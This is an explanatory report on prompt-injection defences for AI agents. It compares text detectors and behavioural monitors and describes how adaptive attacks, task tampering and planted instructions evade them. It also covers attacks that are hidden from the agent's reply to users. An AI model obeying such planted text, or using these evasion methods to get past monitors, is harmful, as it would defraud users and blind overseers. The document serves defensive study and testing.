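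False alarms were more predictable, as detectors ranked similarly by false-positive rate on both agent benchmarks (rank correlation 0.67). But a detector's false-positive rate on ordinary prose was a poor predictor of its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the two sets of tool outputs.

The bank confirmation that PIGuard scored 1.00 is typical of these errors. Its only message is "Password updated." Raising PIGuard's threshold enough to let such outputs pass also lets most attacks through. PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's injections at the default threshold and 2.1% at the higher one.

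Some of the figures are less precise than they look. The detection tests on AgentDojo used 585 benign outputs, and 1% of that is about six, so a few unusual outputs can move the threshold a lot. The Llama judge's 55.3% has a 95% interval of 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu also set each threshold on the same benign outputs used for the test, which favours the detectors, because a company has to choose its threshold in advance. Liu is the study's only author and used Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text. The code is public, so others can check the results.

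Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds because all the attacks were static, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would lower them. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker.

### How training data inflates scores

PIGuard's developers published their training data, and Liu searched it for material from the benchmarks and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, complete with the surrounding emails, tables and code. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and none of the test half appears in PIGuard's data, so the developers followed the usual practice of keeping test data out of training. But both halves came from the same generator and are embedded in the same kinds of document, so a high score on the test half is weak evidence that PIGuard would do well on other inputs.

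PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, this time as short standalone prompts. On τ-bench, where the attacks appear inside product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with an attack that was new to it. Having seen the exact wording in training did not help once the text around the attack had changed.

Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. Horizon-Labs' results support this. It led on both agent benchmarks, and its training data includes documents and tool responses with planted instructions. A search of the relevant datasets found no attack from any of the three benchmarks, though it could find only exact copies. Sheltron fits less well, because its developers also trained it on agent inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of attacks on AgentDojo. Only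 PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough public information for an audit. Wolf Defender's AgentDojo score warrants some caution because its developers evaluated it on a benchmark built from AgentDojo's attacks and haven't released its training data.

Fomin measured the same effect across 18 datasets. His detectors are probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes a text. When every dataset contributed to both training and testing, a probe on one Llama model had an AUC of 0.996. When he kept a whole dataset out of training and tested on that one, the AUC was 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

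A probe can score high in the first test by learning which dataset a text came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign text, so for these the dataset determines the correct label. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. Fomin doesn't attribute the whole gap to this shortcut, because switching off the 14 features that depended most on particular datasets hardly changed the result. He also tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

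Chen and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from the training data itself. Their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, learns from pairs of pages that are identical except for the injection, so the topic and layout can't reveal which page is which. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean copy x⁻, training minimises

½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here f is the detector's raw score. The first part, binary cross-entropy (BCE), penalises a wrong label on either page. The second part adds a penalty unless the attacked page scores higher than its clean copy by a margin of about m, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean HTML pages, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 98% of attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about as many attacks but wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the clean pages. On Markdown,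 the detector's false positive rate rose to 7.4%.

Those results come from pages in the same collection that supplied the training data, and Fomin found that this kind of test overstates performance. The pairs prevent a detector from exploiting differences between attacked and clean pages, but they don't test it on another company's emails or database records. Attacks also change over time. New combinations of attack type, position and goal appeared in every quarter of 2026, and attempts to change the agent's role grew from 21.4% of distinct injections in late 2025 to 34.8% by September 2026.

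### Attacks that most detectors miss

BIPIA sorts its attacks by goal, which let Liu look for gaps that don't show up in an average. The largest gap was on task-irrelevant injections, which ask the agent to do something unrelated and usually harmless. PIGuard, whose training data included BIPIA material, caught 93% of these. The first Prompt Guard came next with 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

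An injected request for unrelated work may do little damage if a detector misses it. Task-relevant injections, which change how the agent answers the user's own question, are closer to task tampering. Sheltron caught 87% of these injections, while the Qwen judge caught 1%. On attacks involving active code, Sheltron caught 16% and the Qwen judge caught 61%.

The judge may have done poorly because it was asked about actions the user hadn't requested, and an altered answer isn't obviously an action. A broader question might catch more of these attacks, but Liu didn't test other wordings, and it's unknown how many false alarms a broader question would add.

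Giving a detector the user's request doesn't always help. Sheltron can take the request as input, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. When Liu included the request, detection on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and false positives on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. This is probably because Sheltron wasn't trained on such inputs.

All three benchmarks plant instructions, so none of these rates covers version B.

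### How many alarms are real

Suppose that an agent reads 20 tool outputs in a task with no attack, and that its detector has a 1% false-positive rate. If false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because outputs in the same format tend to get similar scores. Liu's data give a rough idea of the difference. AgentDojo tasks have 3.5 outputs on average, so PIGuard's 29.5% false-alarm rate would stop about 70% of tasks if alarms were independent and all tasks were equally long. It actually stopped 60%, so the simple formula overestimates the disruption somewhat but gives the right order of magnitude.

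If each task involves 20 tool outputs, a detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05% to keep false alarms below 1% of clean tasks. When Jacob and colleagues tested their own detector, it caught 94.8% of injections at a false-positive rate of 1%, but 47.5% at 0.05%.

The second calculation concerns how many alarms are true. Suppose that one tool output in 10,000 contains an injection, and that a detector catches 82.2% of injections with 1% false positives, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo. In a million outputs:

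- 100 contain injections, and the detector flags about 82 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and it flags 9,999 of them.

Only about one alarm in 123 is a real attack, so someone who has to review each alarm would probably start approving the flagged outputs without reading them.

The best detectors in the study had false-positive rates below 1%. At its default threshold, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of clean τ-bench outputs. Liu doesn't give its detection rate at that threshold, but even if it caught all 100 injections in a million outputs, it would also raise 6,999 false alarms, so only one alarm in 71 would be real.

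Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo, but 339 outputs are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. A detector with a true rate of 0.9% would raise none on that many outputs about one time in twenty. At 82.2% detection, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.008% for half of all alarms to be true. Confirming that rate would take about 36,000 clean outputs without an alarm, far more than either benchmark contains.

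These results depend heavily on how common attacks are. At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages, true alarms would be rarer still. In an inbox under active attack, injections could be much more common than one in 10,000. If one output in 100 contained an injection, the detector that catches 82.2% of injections with a 1% false positive rate would raise 8,220 true alarms and 9,900 false ones per million outputs, so about 45% of its alarms would be true.

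## Monitoring what the agent does

Planted text can be harmless except for its effect on one particular agent. In *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, Vissers describes such an attack, which his company, Blue41, found in an email assistant. The assistant sorts incoming mail by rules that its users write, such as one that sends invoices to the finance department. It normally reads the body of an email to decide which rule applies. The attacker adds a short comment that lists a couple of labels and presents them as the ones to sort by. The assistant follows those labels, so an outsider can choose where the email goes.

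The comment works only because of how this assistant picks its rules, which a general-purpose text detector has no information about. The comment contains no threats and doesn't tell the assistant to ignore its instructions.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which the planted text describes a company procedure for new staff that requires the messages in every Slack channel to be sent to an outside address for an audit. The text got past PromptArmor, a defence that looks for injected instructions in tool outputs. But however the text is worded, the attack works only if the agent sends the company's messages to that address, which the user never asked it to do.

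Behavioural monitoring evaluates the agent's tool calls, their arguments and their sequence instead of the text the agent reads. It can therefore catch an attack without recognising the wording, and can also catch failures that involve no attacker. Carignan (2026), in *When Guardrails Break*, points out that an agent may do damage because of an injection, because somebody misuses it, or because it pursues a legitimate goal in a harmful way, and that a company needs to stop the damage in each case. Carignan works for Darktrace, which, like Blue41, sells behavioural monitoring.

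To detect a wrong action, a monitor needs a baseline, which can be the agent's past behaviour or the user's request. Some newer monitors rerun the agent to test whether untrusted text caused the action.

### Comparing a run with past runs

Blue41 and Darktrace both build a profile of normal activity and look for departures from it. Vissers lists unfamiliar tool calls, changed workflows and unusual data transfers as examples. Darktrace's profile also covers the people, devices and data around the agent. Neither author gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

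TraceAegis, a research system from the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, shows how a profile can work. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe the following steps:

1. A gateway between the agent and its tools logs every call with its input, output and position in the sequence. The monitor doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.
2. Software sorts the tools into levels according to the order in which normal runs use them. Tools on the same level can swap places.
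3. The software splits each run into short units. If a clinic's agent analyses a patient's symptoms and then refers the patient to both orthopaedics and psychiatry, each referral gets its own unit.
4. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
5. When a new run arrives, the software checks whether each of its units has occurred before. If they all have, a model checks whether the conditions hold. A failure at either stage raises an alarm.

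The test used two simulated agents, one for a clinic and one for company purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs each. In half of the abnormal runs, the agent called its tools in a new order. In the rest, the order was familiar but the content didn't fit. For example, the agent sent a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal runs in the clinic and 93.3% in purchasing. Liu, Ruan and colleagues don't give false-positive rates, but their precision and accuracy figures imply about 3% and 7%. The rates are much higher with the smaller Gemma 3 27B, at about 36% and 22% by the same calculation.

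The profile also helped. Of the clinic's 150 runs with a familiar order and unsuitable content, DeepSeek-V3 caught 113 without the profile and 148 with it.

TraceAegis also detected 132 of 140 abnormal sequences in a security exercise on a real system that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the verification that the report was supposed to cover. The results for this exercise don't include a false-positive rate.

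All three agents follow a set procedure, which makes them the easiest kind to profile. A general assistant is harder to profile because it may sort mail in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran TraceAegis on the 97 clean tasks in AgentDojo, and it raised a false alarm on 34% to 36% of them, depending on the model behind the agent. They were comparing it with their own system, so the result needs independent confirmation. It is plausible, though, because AgentDojo's tasks vary so much that many legitimate sequences of actions will have no close precedent.

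The past runs a monitor learns from must also be free of attacks. TraceAegis never removes a learned relation between tools, so if an attack were included in the runs treated as normal, the monitor would accept the same sequence from then on.

The attack in Blue41's example would be hard to detect with a simple profile, because the assistant used no unfamiliar tool and applied an existing rule to an incoming email, which it does all day. Vissers doesn't claim that Blue41's monitor caught the attack. A profile that recorded which content usually leads to which rule, as TraceAegis does for symptoms and referrals, might flag that finance had received an email with no invoice in it.

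### Comparing an action with the user's request

A task-alignment check tests whether a proposed action serves the user's request. It needs no history, so it can handle a request the agent has never had before. Jia, Wu and colleagues introduced one such check in *The Task Shield* (2024). A language model identifies the instructions that arise during a task and scores how much each contributes to the user's goals. Task Shield blocks a tool call before it runs if the model judges that the call doesn't serve the user's task. In version A of the bill payment, it should stop the transfer to a stranger.

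Deciding whether an action contributes to a goal takes judgement. To pay a bill, an agent may have to open an attachment, look up a contact and check the account balance, even though the user mentioned none of these steps. A strict check will block some of them, but a lenient one will allow an attacker's action if the planted text presents it as necessary.

In the tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Task Shield wrongly intervened in 10% to 23% of clean AgentDojo tasks. Attacks disguised as tool documentation succeeded in 5.7% to 12.1% of attempts, compared with 2.1% to 6.3% for two other attack types.

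Task Shield also did little to help users get their tasks done under attack. Agents completed between 37% and 53% of tasks with it and between 40% and 58% without it. On two of the three models, it reduced the number of tasks completed, even though it stopped most of the attacks. A likely reason is that blocking a call often leaves the agent unable to finish.

Results also vary between models. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) ran an attack from AgentDojo that imitates an urgent note from the user. Task Shield cut the attack's success rate from 22.0% to 0.1% on Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 37.6% to 11.1% on Qwen3-235B. Task Shield's developers had tested it on one benchmark and one family of models, and they warn that it may perform worse with weaker models and against adaptive attackers.

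### Testing what caused an action

An agent may send an email because the user asked for it or because a web page contained an instruction to send it. The tool call can look the same in both cases. AttriGuard and AgentSentry are meant to distinguish the two cases by changing the untrusted text and checking whether the agent still proposes the same action.

He and colleagues express this as a difference between two probabilities. Let c be a proposed tool call and H the agent's full context. Let H⁰ be the same context with the facts in the tool outputs intact, but without their power to steer the agent. Then

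control effect of c = log P(c | H) − log P(c | H⁰)

A value near zero means that the agent would have made the call anyway. A large value means that the call depended on steering by the untrusted text. Commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, and no one can construct H⁰ exactly, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison:

1. The agent reads the tool outputs as usual and proposes a call, which AttriGuard holds.
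2. A language model rewrites the outputs to make them less commanding. It turns structured data into plain sentences, changes an order addressed to "you" into a report that the text contains an order, and weakens claims that an action is necessary.
3. AttriGuard gives the agent the rewritten outputs, together with an unchanged record of its earlier actions, and asks for the next action again. Keeping the record fixed prevents small differences from accumulating over several steps.
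4. If the second answer contains the same call with the same arguments, the original call runs. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, another model decides whether the original call fits the user's request. If no call to that tool appears, AttriGuard blocks the original and returns a warning.

AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for its test, because rewriting can drop or blur details that the agent needs for its tool-call arguments. Letting the agent work from the rewritten text alone would take less computation but risk losing those details.

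Across four models, no static attack succeeded against AttriGuard, and agents lost about 3% of their usefulness. Token use roughly doubled. These figures exclude 62 of AgentDojo's 944 combinations of task and attack, which He and colleagues removed because AttriGuard isn't designed to handle them. Either the attack targeted only the agent's written answer, or the user had let untrusted content decide what the attacker wanted to control. Their example of the latter is a user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit.

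AgentSentry removes suspicious passages instead of rewriting everything. After each tool output, it saves the agent's state and performs trial runs in which no tool call takes effect. One trial asks whether the output is trying to control the agent, and if so, which passages do this and what action they call for. AgentSentry deletes those passages from a copy of the output and asks the agent for its next action again, with the user's request unchanged. For the agent's pending action a, it calculates

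S = p(a | original output) − p(a | output without the passages)

Here p is the share of trials in which the agent proposes exactly the same tools and arguments. The published tests used one trial of each type, so S was 1 if the action disappeared after the deletion and 0 if it remained. AgentSentry raises an alarm if S is positive and the deletion also removes the action that the passages called for. It also checks for a gradual shift over three consecutive outputs, and for a later action that matches one it has already traced to planted text.

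In one test, the user asked the agent to schedule a lunch, and the description of a calendar event contained an instruction to forward the user's email. The agent first looked up a contact and created the event. It still proposed both actions when AgentSentry removed the planted passage, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent then proposed to read the user's unread email. It didn't propose this with the passage removed, so AgentSentry blocked the action, and the agent finished the task using the cleaned text.

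### Four monitors on the same benchmark

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested all four monitors on AgentDojo with the same three types of static attack. The ranges below cover GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. The ProtectAI detector is the version 2 text classifier that also did poorly in the earlier tests on tool outputs.

| Defence | Clean tasks with a false alarm | Attack success rate | Users' tasks completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
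|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.2–38.9% | 40.2–57.7% | 72.2–85.6% |
| ProtectAI text detector | 60.8–65.0% | 9.8–17.9% | 17.8–30.2% | 36.1–54.6% |
| TraceAegis | 34.0–36.1% | 1.9–2.8% | 41.6–50.7% | 58.8–66.0% |
| Task Shield | 10.3–22.7% | 4.9–6.7% | 36.7–53.1% | 69.1–76.3% |
| AttriGuard | 20.6–25.8% | 1.5–7.3% | 67.7–74.9% | 71.1–76.3% |
| AgentSentry | 2.1–5.2% | 0% | 71.7–82.5% | 75.3–80.4% |

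The false-alarm rates in the table are per task, while most of the earlier figures for text detectors are per tool output. A monitor that wrongly intervenes in 5% of tasks is therefore much better than a detector that wrongly flags 5% of outputs.

False alarms also do more harm with some monitors than with others. AttriGuard intervened in more than a fifth of clean tasks, yet agents completed only 1 to 9 percentage points fewer of them than with no defence. The agent receives a warning and can carry on, so many of the interventions did not stop it from completing the task. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the 3% loss that AttriGuard's developers found.

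AgentSentry gains even more from letting the agent continue after an alarm. In one part of AgentDojo, agents protected by the full system completed 92.3% of users' tasks under attack. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues changed the system to stop the task at every alarm, agents completed 55.4%. No attack succeeded against either version.

The results that put AgentSentry ahead come from its own developers, and the samples are small. With three different models, it raised false alarms on two, five and four of 97 tasks. For the model with five, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 1.7% to 11.6%. In the developers' other experiments, it wrongly intervened in 9 of 96 clean tasks with long sequences of steps, and in 6 of 36 clean tasks they built to accompany adaptive attacks.

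When attacks are rare, most alarms will be false here too. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and AgentSentry catches it but also flags 4.1% of clean tasks (the middle of the three figures), it would raise about 41 false alarms and one true one.

No one has published comparable figures for these four monitors in everyday use. The nearest test used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, but with invented files and sandboxed tools. AgentSentry raised an alarm there in 113 of 120 attacked workflows and in 2 of 60 clean ones.

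### When the alarm comes too late

Task Shield, AttriGuard and AgentSentry check each call before it runs, while TraceAegis examines the log of a run afterwards. In the security exercise, one attack replaced a normal web address with a script that opened a connection to an outside machine, and one of the agent's tools ran it. TraceAegis found the change in the log, which helps an investigator but doesn't recover any data already sent out.

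Checking calls before they run takes time. AgentSentry raised the average duration of a clean task with Qwen3-Max from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. A company that can't accept the delay may choose to let calls run and review them afterwards.

Carignan argues for automatic containment because an agent can expose data or change records before an analyst can investigate an alert. She wants the response to be narrow, such as blocking one connection, since shutting down the wrong process could do more harm than the original problem. Automatic containment also makes false alarms more disruptive, because it interrupts somebody's work before an analyst can dismiss the alert.

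Some attacks also do all their damage in one call that the agent has permission to make. An assistant that can read a mailbox and send email can leak a secret in a single message. In one of AgentSentry's long tests, the attack made the agent collect information that the user hadn't asked for and include it in an email that the user had requested, sent to the correct recipient. The sending call looked normal, and the problem was in what the agent had read several steps earlier. Monitoring the sequence of steps helped a lot in this test. AgentSentry let through 7 of 48 such attacks, compared with 43 when its check for gradual shifts was switched off.

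### Attacks that the agent's reply doesn't mention

A user may notice an attack that a monitor misses if the agent's final reply reveals it. Lee and colleagues divided successful attacks into those that the reply revealed and those that it didn't. They ran 949 combinations of user task and attack from AgentDojo on each of four models and used GPT-4o to judge whether the reply revealed the attack. On a sample, GPT-4o's judgements agreed well with people's, though people did not check every defence.

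Whether the agent's reply reveals a successful injection depends heavily on the attack. On Qwen3-235B, an attack that imitates an urgent note from the user succeeded in 37.6% of attempts, and in 29.7% the reply gave no sign of it. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack that forges the markers between turns of a conversation succeeded in 32.1% of attempts, but in only 2.6% did the reply give no sign of it.

Agents tend to report whatever they did last, which is the main reason their replies don't reveal some successful attacks. Of the successful attacks that stayed hidden, 67.7% came from runs in which the agent went back to the user's task afterwards, while 70.9% of those that the reply revealed came from runs that ended with the attacker's action.

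Lee and colleagues then designed an attack to produce hidden successes. With no defence, it succeeded without a trace in the reply in 17.9% to 38.5% of attempts. Task Shield blocked most of these, but the attacks that still succeeded were more likely to stay hidden:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Share hidden | Attack success, Task Shield | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 65% | 11.2% | 96% |
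| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 73% | 5.2% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 47% | 4.0% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 80% | 20.2% | 89% |

The shares under Task Shield are rough for Llama and GPT-4o-mini because they are based on fewer than 50 successful attacks. Still, a user who relies on the agent's reply would miss most of the attacks that the monitor missed.

These results also support monitoring, because the attacker's action appears in the log of tool calls whether or not the reply mentions it. A monitor that reads the log therefore has evidence that the user doesn't see. The study covers single requests to agents that don't show their intermediate steps. A user who can watch each step, or who continues the conversation, has more chances to notice the attacker's action.

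### Tampering with the user's own task

The attacks so far mostly make the agent do something extra, which a monitor can look for. In task tampering, the agent does what the user asked but gets a detail wrong, such as an amount or a recipient. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) at Amazon built a benchmark for this, with 90 cases in three simulated settings: an office, an open-source software project and an online marketplace.

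In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a successful attack changes only the amount.

For each case, the benchmark has several versions of the planted text. All are aimed at the same harmful result, but each is meant to give the agent a different false belief. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded, averaged over five models, with no defence, with the component of the DRIFT system that finds and deletes injected text, and with Progent, which restricts tool calls.

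| What the planted text misrepresents | Example in the refund case | No defence | Detection and removal | Tool policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | The agent should pay the higher sum | 15.0% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% | 18.6% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| The available actions | The system can't process a smaller sum | 19.0% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
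| The meaning of an observation | The recorded sum leaves out an allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| The current state | The authorised refund is the higher sum | 18.6% | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| All attacks, including combinations | | 17.0% | 6.6% | 15.4% |

Detection and removal worked well on text that tells the agent what to aim for, which is what most injection benchmarks test. It did much worse on false statements about the current state or the meaning of a record. In a closer look at two of the models, it completely removed 78% to 85% of attacks on the objective, but only 26% to 34% of attacks on observations and state. The gap remained after Zhang, Bertran and colleagues had the attacks rewritten to be harder to detect, so a few telltale phrases don't explain it.

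The tool policy, Progent, blocked only eight of the 116 harmful calls that agents attempted under it on the two models. Progent has a language model write rules for each task that specify which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. The rules have to permit the refund tool because the user asked for a refund, and they often can't fix the amount in advance because the agent has to look it up during the task. Progent also reduced the share of clean tasks that agents completed from 95.3% to 74.9%.

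The full version of DRIFT includes a task-alignment check, which blocked none of the 57 harmful calls that agents attempted. This is expected, because issuing a refund does serve a request to settle a refund dispute. A separate check on arguments blocked three of the calls.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues didn't test TraceAegis, Task Shield, AttriGuard or AgentSentry. AttriGuard might catch the inflated refund, because its rewriting weakens claims about what is necessary, and the agent could then go back to the figure in the order record. AgentSentry would probably have more trouble, since its trial run deliberately ignores ordinary statements of fact. In its developers' adaptive tests, 2 of the 19 attacks that worked on an undefended agent also got past AgentSentry, and both presented a false recipient as routine information.

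The benchmark has some limits as a guide to real use. Every request in it states which source should settle the disputed point, and people rarely write so carefully. It also places the planted text where the agent is sure to need it, while a real attacker has to guess what the user will ask. Even with no defence, 83% of attempts failed on average. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and newer ones may do better.

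### Whether a forged bill counts

Version B of the bill payment, with its false account number, passes both a comparison with past runs and a task-alignment check. The causal tests would miss it too. AttriGuard's rewriting would keep the account number because it is information rather than a command, so the agent would propose the same payment again, and AgentSentry would find no passage to remove.

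A vendor could fairly reply that this is fraud and that no one should expect an injection monitor to stop it. He et al. set a similar limit by excluding tasks in which the user lets outside content decide a critical argument.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues offer a way to test the objection. They call planted content an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. If the source has that authority but lies, they call the content misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect. By this test, the user's instructions affect how to classify version B. If the user says to take account numbers from the company's supplier records, the email has no authority over the number, and the false number is an injection. If the user says only to pay the bill in the inbox, and the company keeps no such records, nothing available to the agent settles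 the matter. The benchmark leaves such cases out, although its authors don't rule out that some are injections.

The objection is therefore right about the second situation. A monitor that has only the request, the email and the agent's actions can't discover that an account number is false, even with a better model. Someone has to check the number with the supplier.

It is much weaker when the agent could have found the correct answer. In the refund case, the order record showed $899.99, and the user had told the agent to rely on it. An employer could reasonably blame a clerk who paid the higher sum. The buyer committed fraud, but the monitor should still have stopped the agent from ignoring the record.

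Checking each payment against a trusted list of suppliers' account numbers works whether a false number came from an injection, a forger or a typing error. This check is closer to an enforced limit on payments than to detecting unusual behaviour. It protects only the arguments that a company has reliable records for.

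## Detection rates when the attacker adapts

Most of the detection rates so far come from static attacks. An attacker who can test texts against the same detector can evade it more easily than those rates suggest, because only one text has to get through and failed attempts may have no consequences.

Let f(x) be the detector's score for a text x, and t its threshold. An adaptive attacker looks for any text x that meets two conditions:

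f(x) ≤ t, and the agent does what the attacker wants after reading x

A benchmark's detection rate is an average over attacks that someone other than the attacker wrote. An attacker who adapts can use any text that works on the agent, so their chances depend on the detector's worst mistakes, and a benchmark of a few hundred attacks contains almost none of those. A detector can flag 99% of a benchmark and still miss a whole family of attacks that the benchmark leaves out.

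*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. An automated search that could revise the attack text and try again succeeded in 75% of cases.

### How attempts add up

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For a chance p per attempt and k attempts, the formula is

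1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 300 attempts at 1% each, the chance rises to 95%.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some targets are harder than others. If 2% of attempts work on half of an agent's tasks and none work on the other half, the average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on each task would succeed on only 43% of tasks.

Published results flatten out in the same way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, a company that checks AI systems for security flaws. Strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been 38% and 99%.

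An attacker who learns from failures can also do better than the formula predicts. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack DataSentinel, the model's first attempts all failed. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. A test that stopped after the first attempts would have made DataSentinel look secure.

The formula also assumes that nobody stops the attacker from trying again. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that it gets the attacker locked out. If the attacker continues until one of these happens, the chance of success is

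s / (s + c)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the attacker eventually succeeds half the time when each attempt also has a 1% chance of getting them locked out, 9% of the time when that chance is 10%, and 2% of the time when it is 50%. If a detector drops flagged texts but alerts nobody, the attacker is never locked out and can keep trying until something works. An alert that leads to a lockout is therefore much more useful than blocking a text.

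Lockouts are hard to apply to indirect injection, however. Someone who sends hostile emails can open a new account, and someone who plants text on a public web page may not need an account with the victim. A company also can't lock out every sender its detector flags if most of the alarms are false, as they would be at the rates calculated earlier.

The attacker may not need to practise on the victim. Many of the detectors in Liu's study are free to download, so an attacker can run their own copy, revise a text until it passes, and send only the final version, which means the victim's software receives just one attempt. The attacker still has to guess how the victim's agent will respond, and often gets little feedback, since the sender of an email may never learn why an attack failed.

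### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, released their study in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. For most of them, the previously reported attack success rates were near zero.

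Every attack in the study repeats the same four steps: propose some texts, score how well they work, select the best, and update the method for producing the next ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to find which changes to a text would help. They require access to the model's weights, and Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable and used them on only one defence.
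- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model. It proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then makes the approaches that scored well more likely.
- Search keeps a pool of promising texts. One language model rewrites them, another rates the results from 1 to 10, and the best and most varied go back into the pool.
- People also wrote attacks by hand, in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

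Defences that only change the prompt did little. Spotlighting marks part of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool output. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 99% of cases against spotlighting and 95% against prompt sandwiching. Training the agent's model on known attacks didn't help much more. MetaSecAlign, which was trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search reached 96%.

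Four of the twelve defences are detectors that screen text. Nasr and colleagues tested these and MELON, a behavioural check, on 80 combinations of user task and attack from AgentDojo's office, travel and Slack settings. The search could make up to 800 attempts per combination. It used the agent's output and the detector's score and verdict, but didn't need the weights of either model.

| Defence | Static attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median attempts before success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Users' tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
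|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 58.8% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 57.7% |

Prompt Guard made almost no difference on either model. Protect AI's detector about doubled the number of attempts the search needed on Gemini, but the attack still succeeded 90% of the time, and the agent completed barely half as many tasks. On GPT-5 Mini, the attack succeeded 81% of the time against Protect AI's detector and 75% of the time without a defence. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues left out of the 81% any attack in which the detector mistook the secret the attacker wanted for an injection and removed it.

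Google's commercial service Model Armor protected GPT-5 Mini somewhat but had little effect on Gemini. PIGuard resisted attacks best on both models, and it reduced the number of completed tasks as much as Protect AI did. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if tuned to a practical false-positive rate. Liu's results support this doubt, since PIGuard detected almost no attacks on AgentDojo when false positives were held to 1%.

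AgentDojo's standard attack failed every time on GPT-5 Mini, with or without these defences. A company that tested only this attack would have given all six rows of the table a perfect score.

The study's main result, an attack success rate above 90% against most of the defences, holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-5 Mini. On GPT-5 Mini, success rates against the five defences in the table ranged from 49% to 81%. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel would raise these figures, but they didn't test this.

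Many of the successful texts had no obvious sign of harm and didn't clearly contradict the user. They presented the attacker's action as ordinary office procedure. Better filtering is hard partly because a detector that flagged such texts would also flag real office procedures.

### People compared with automated search

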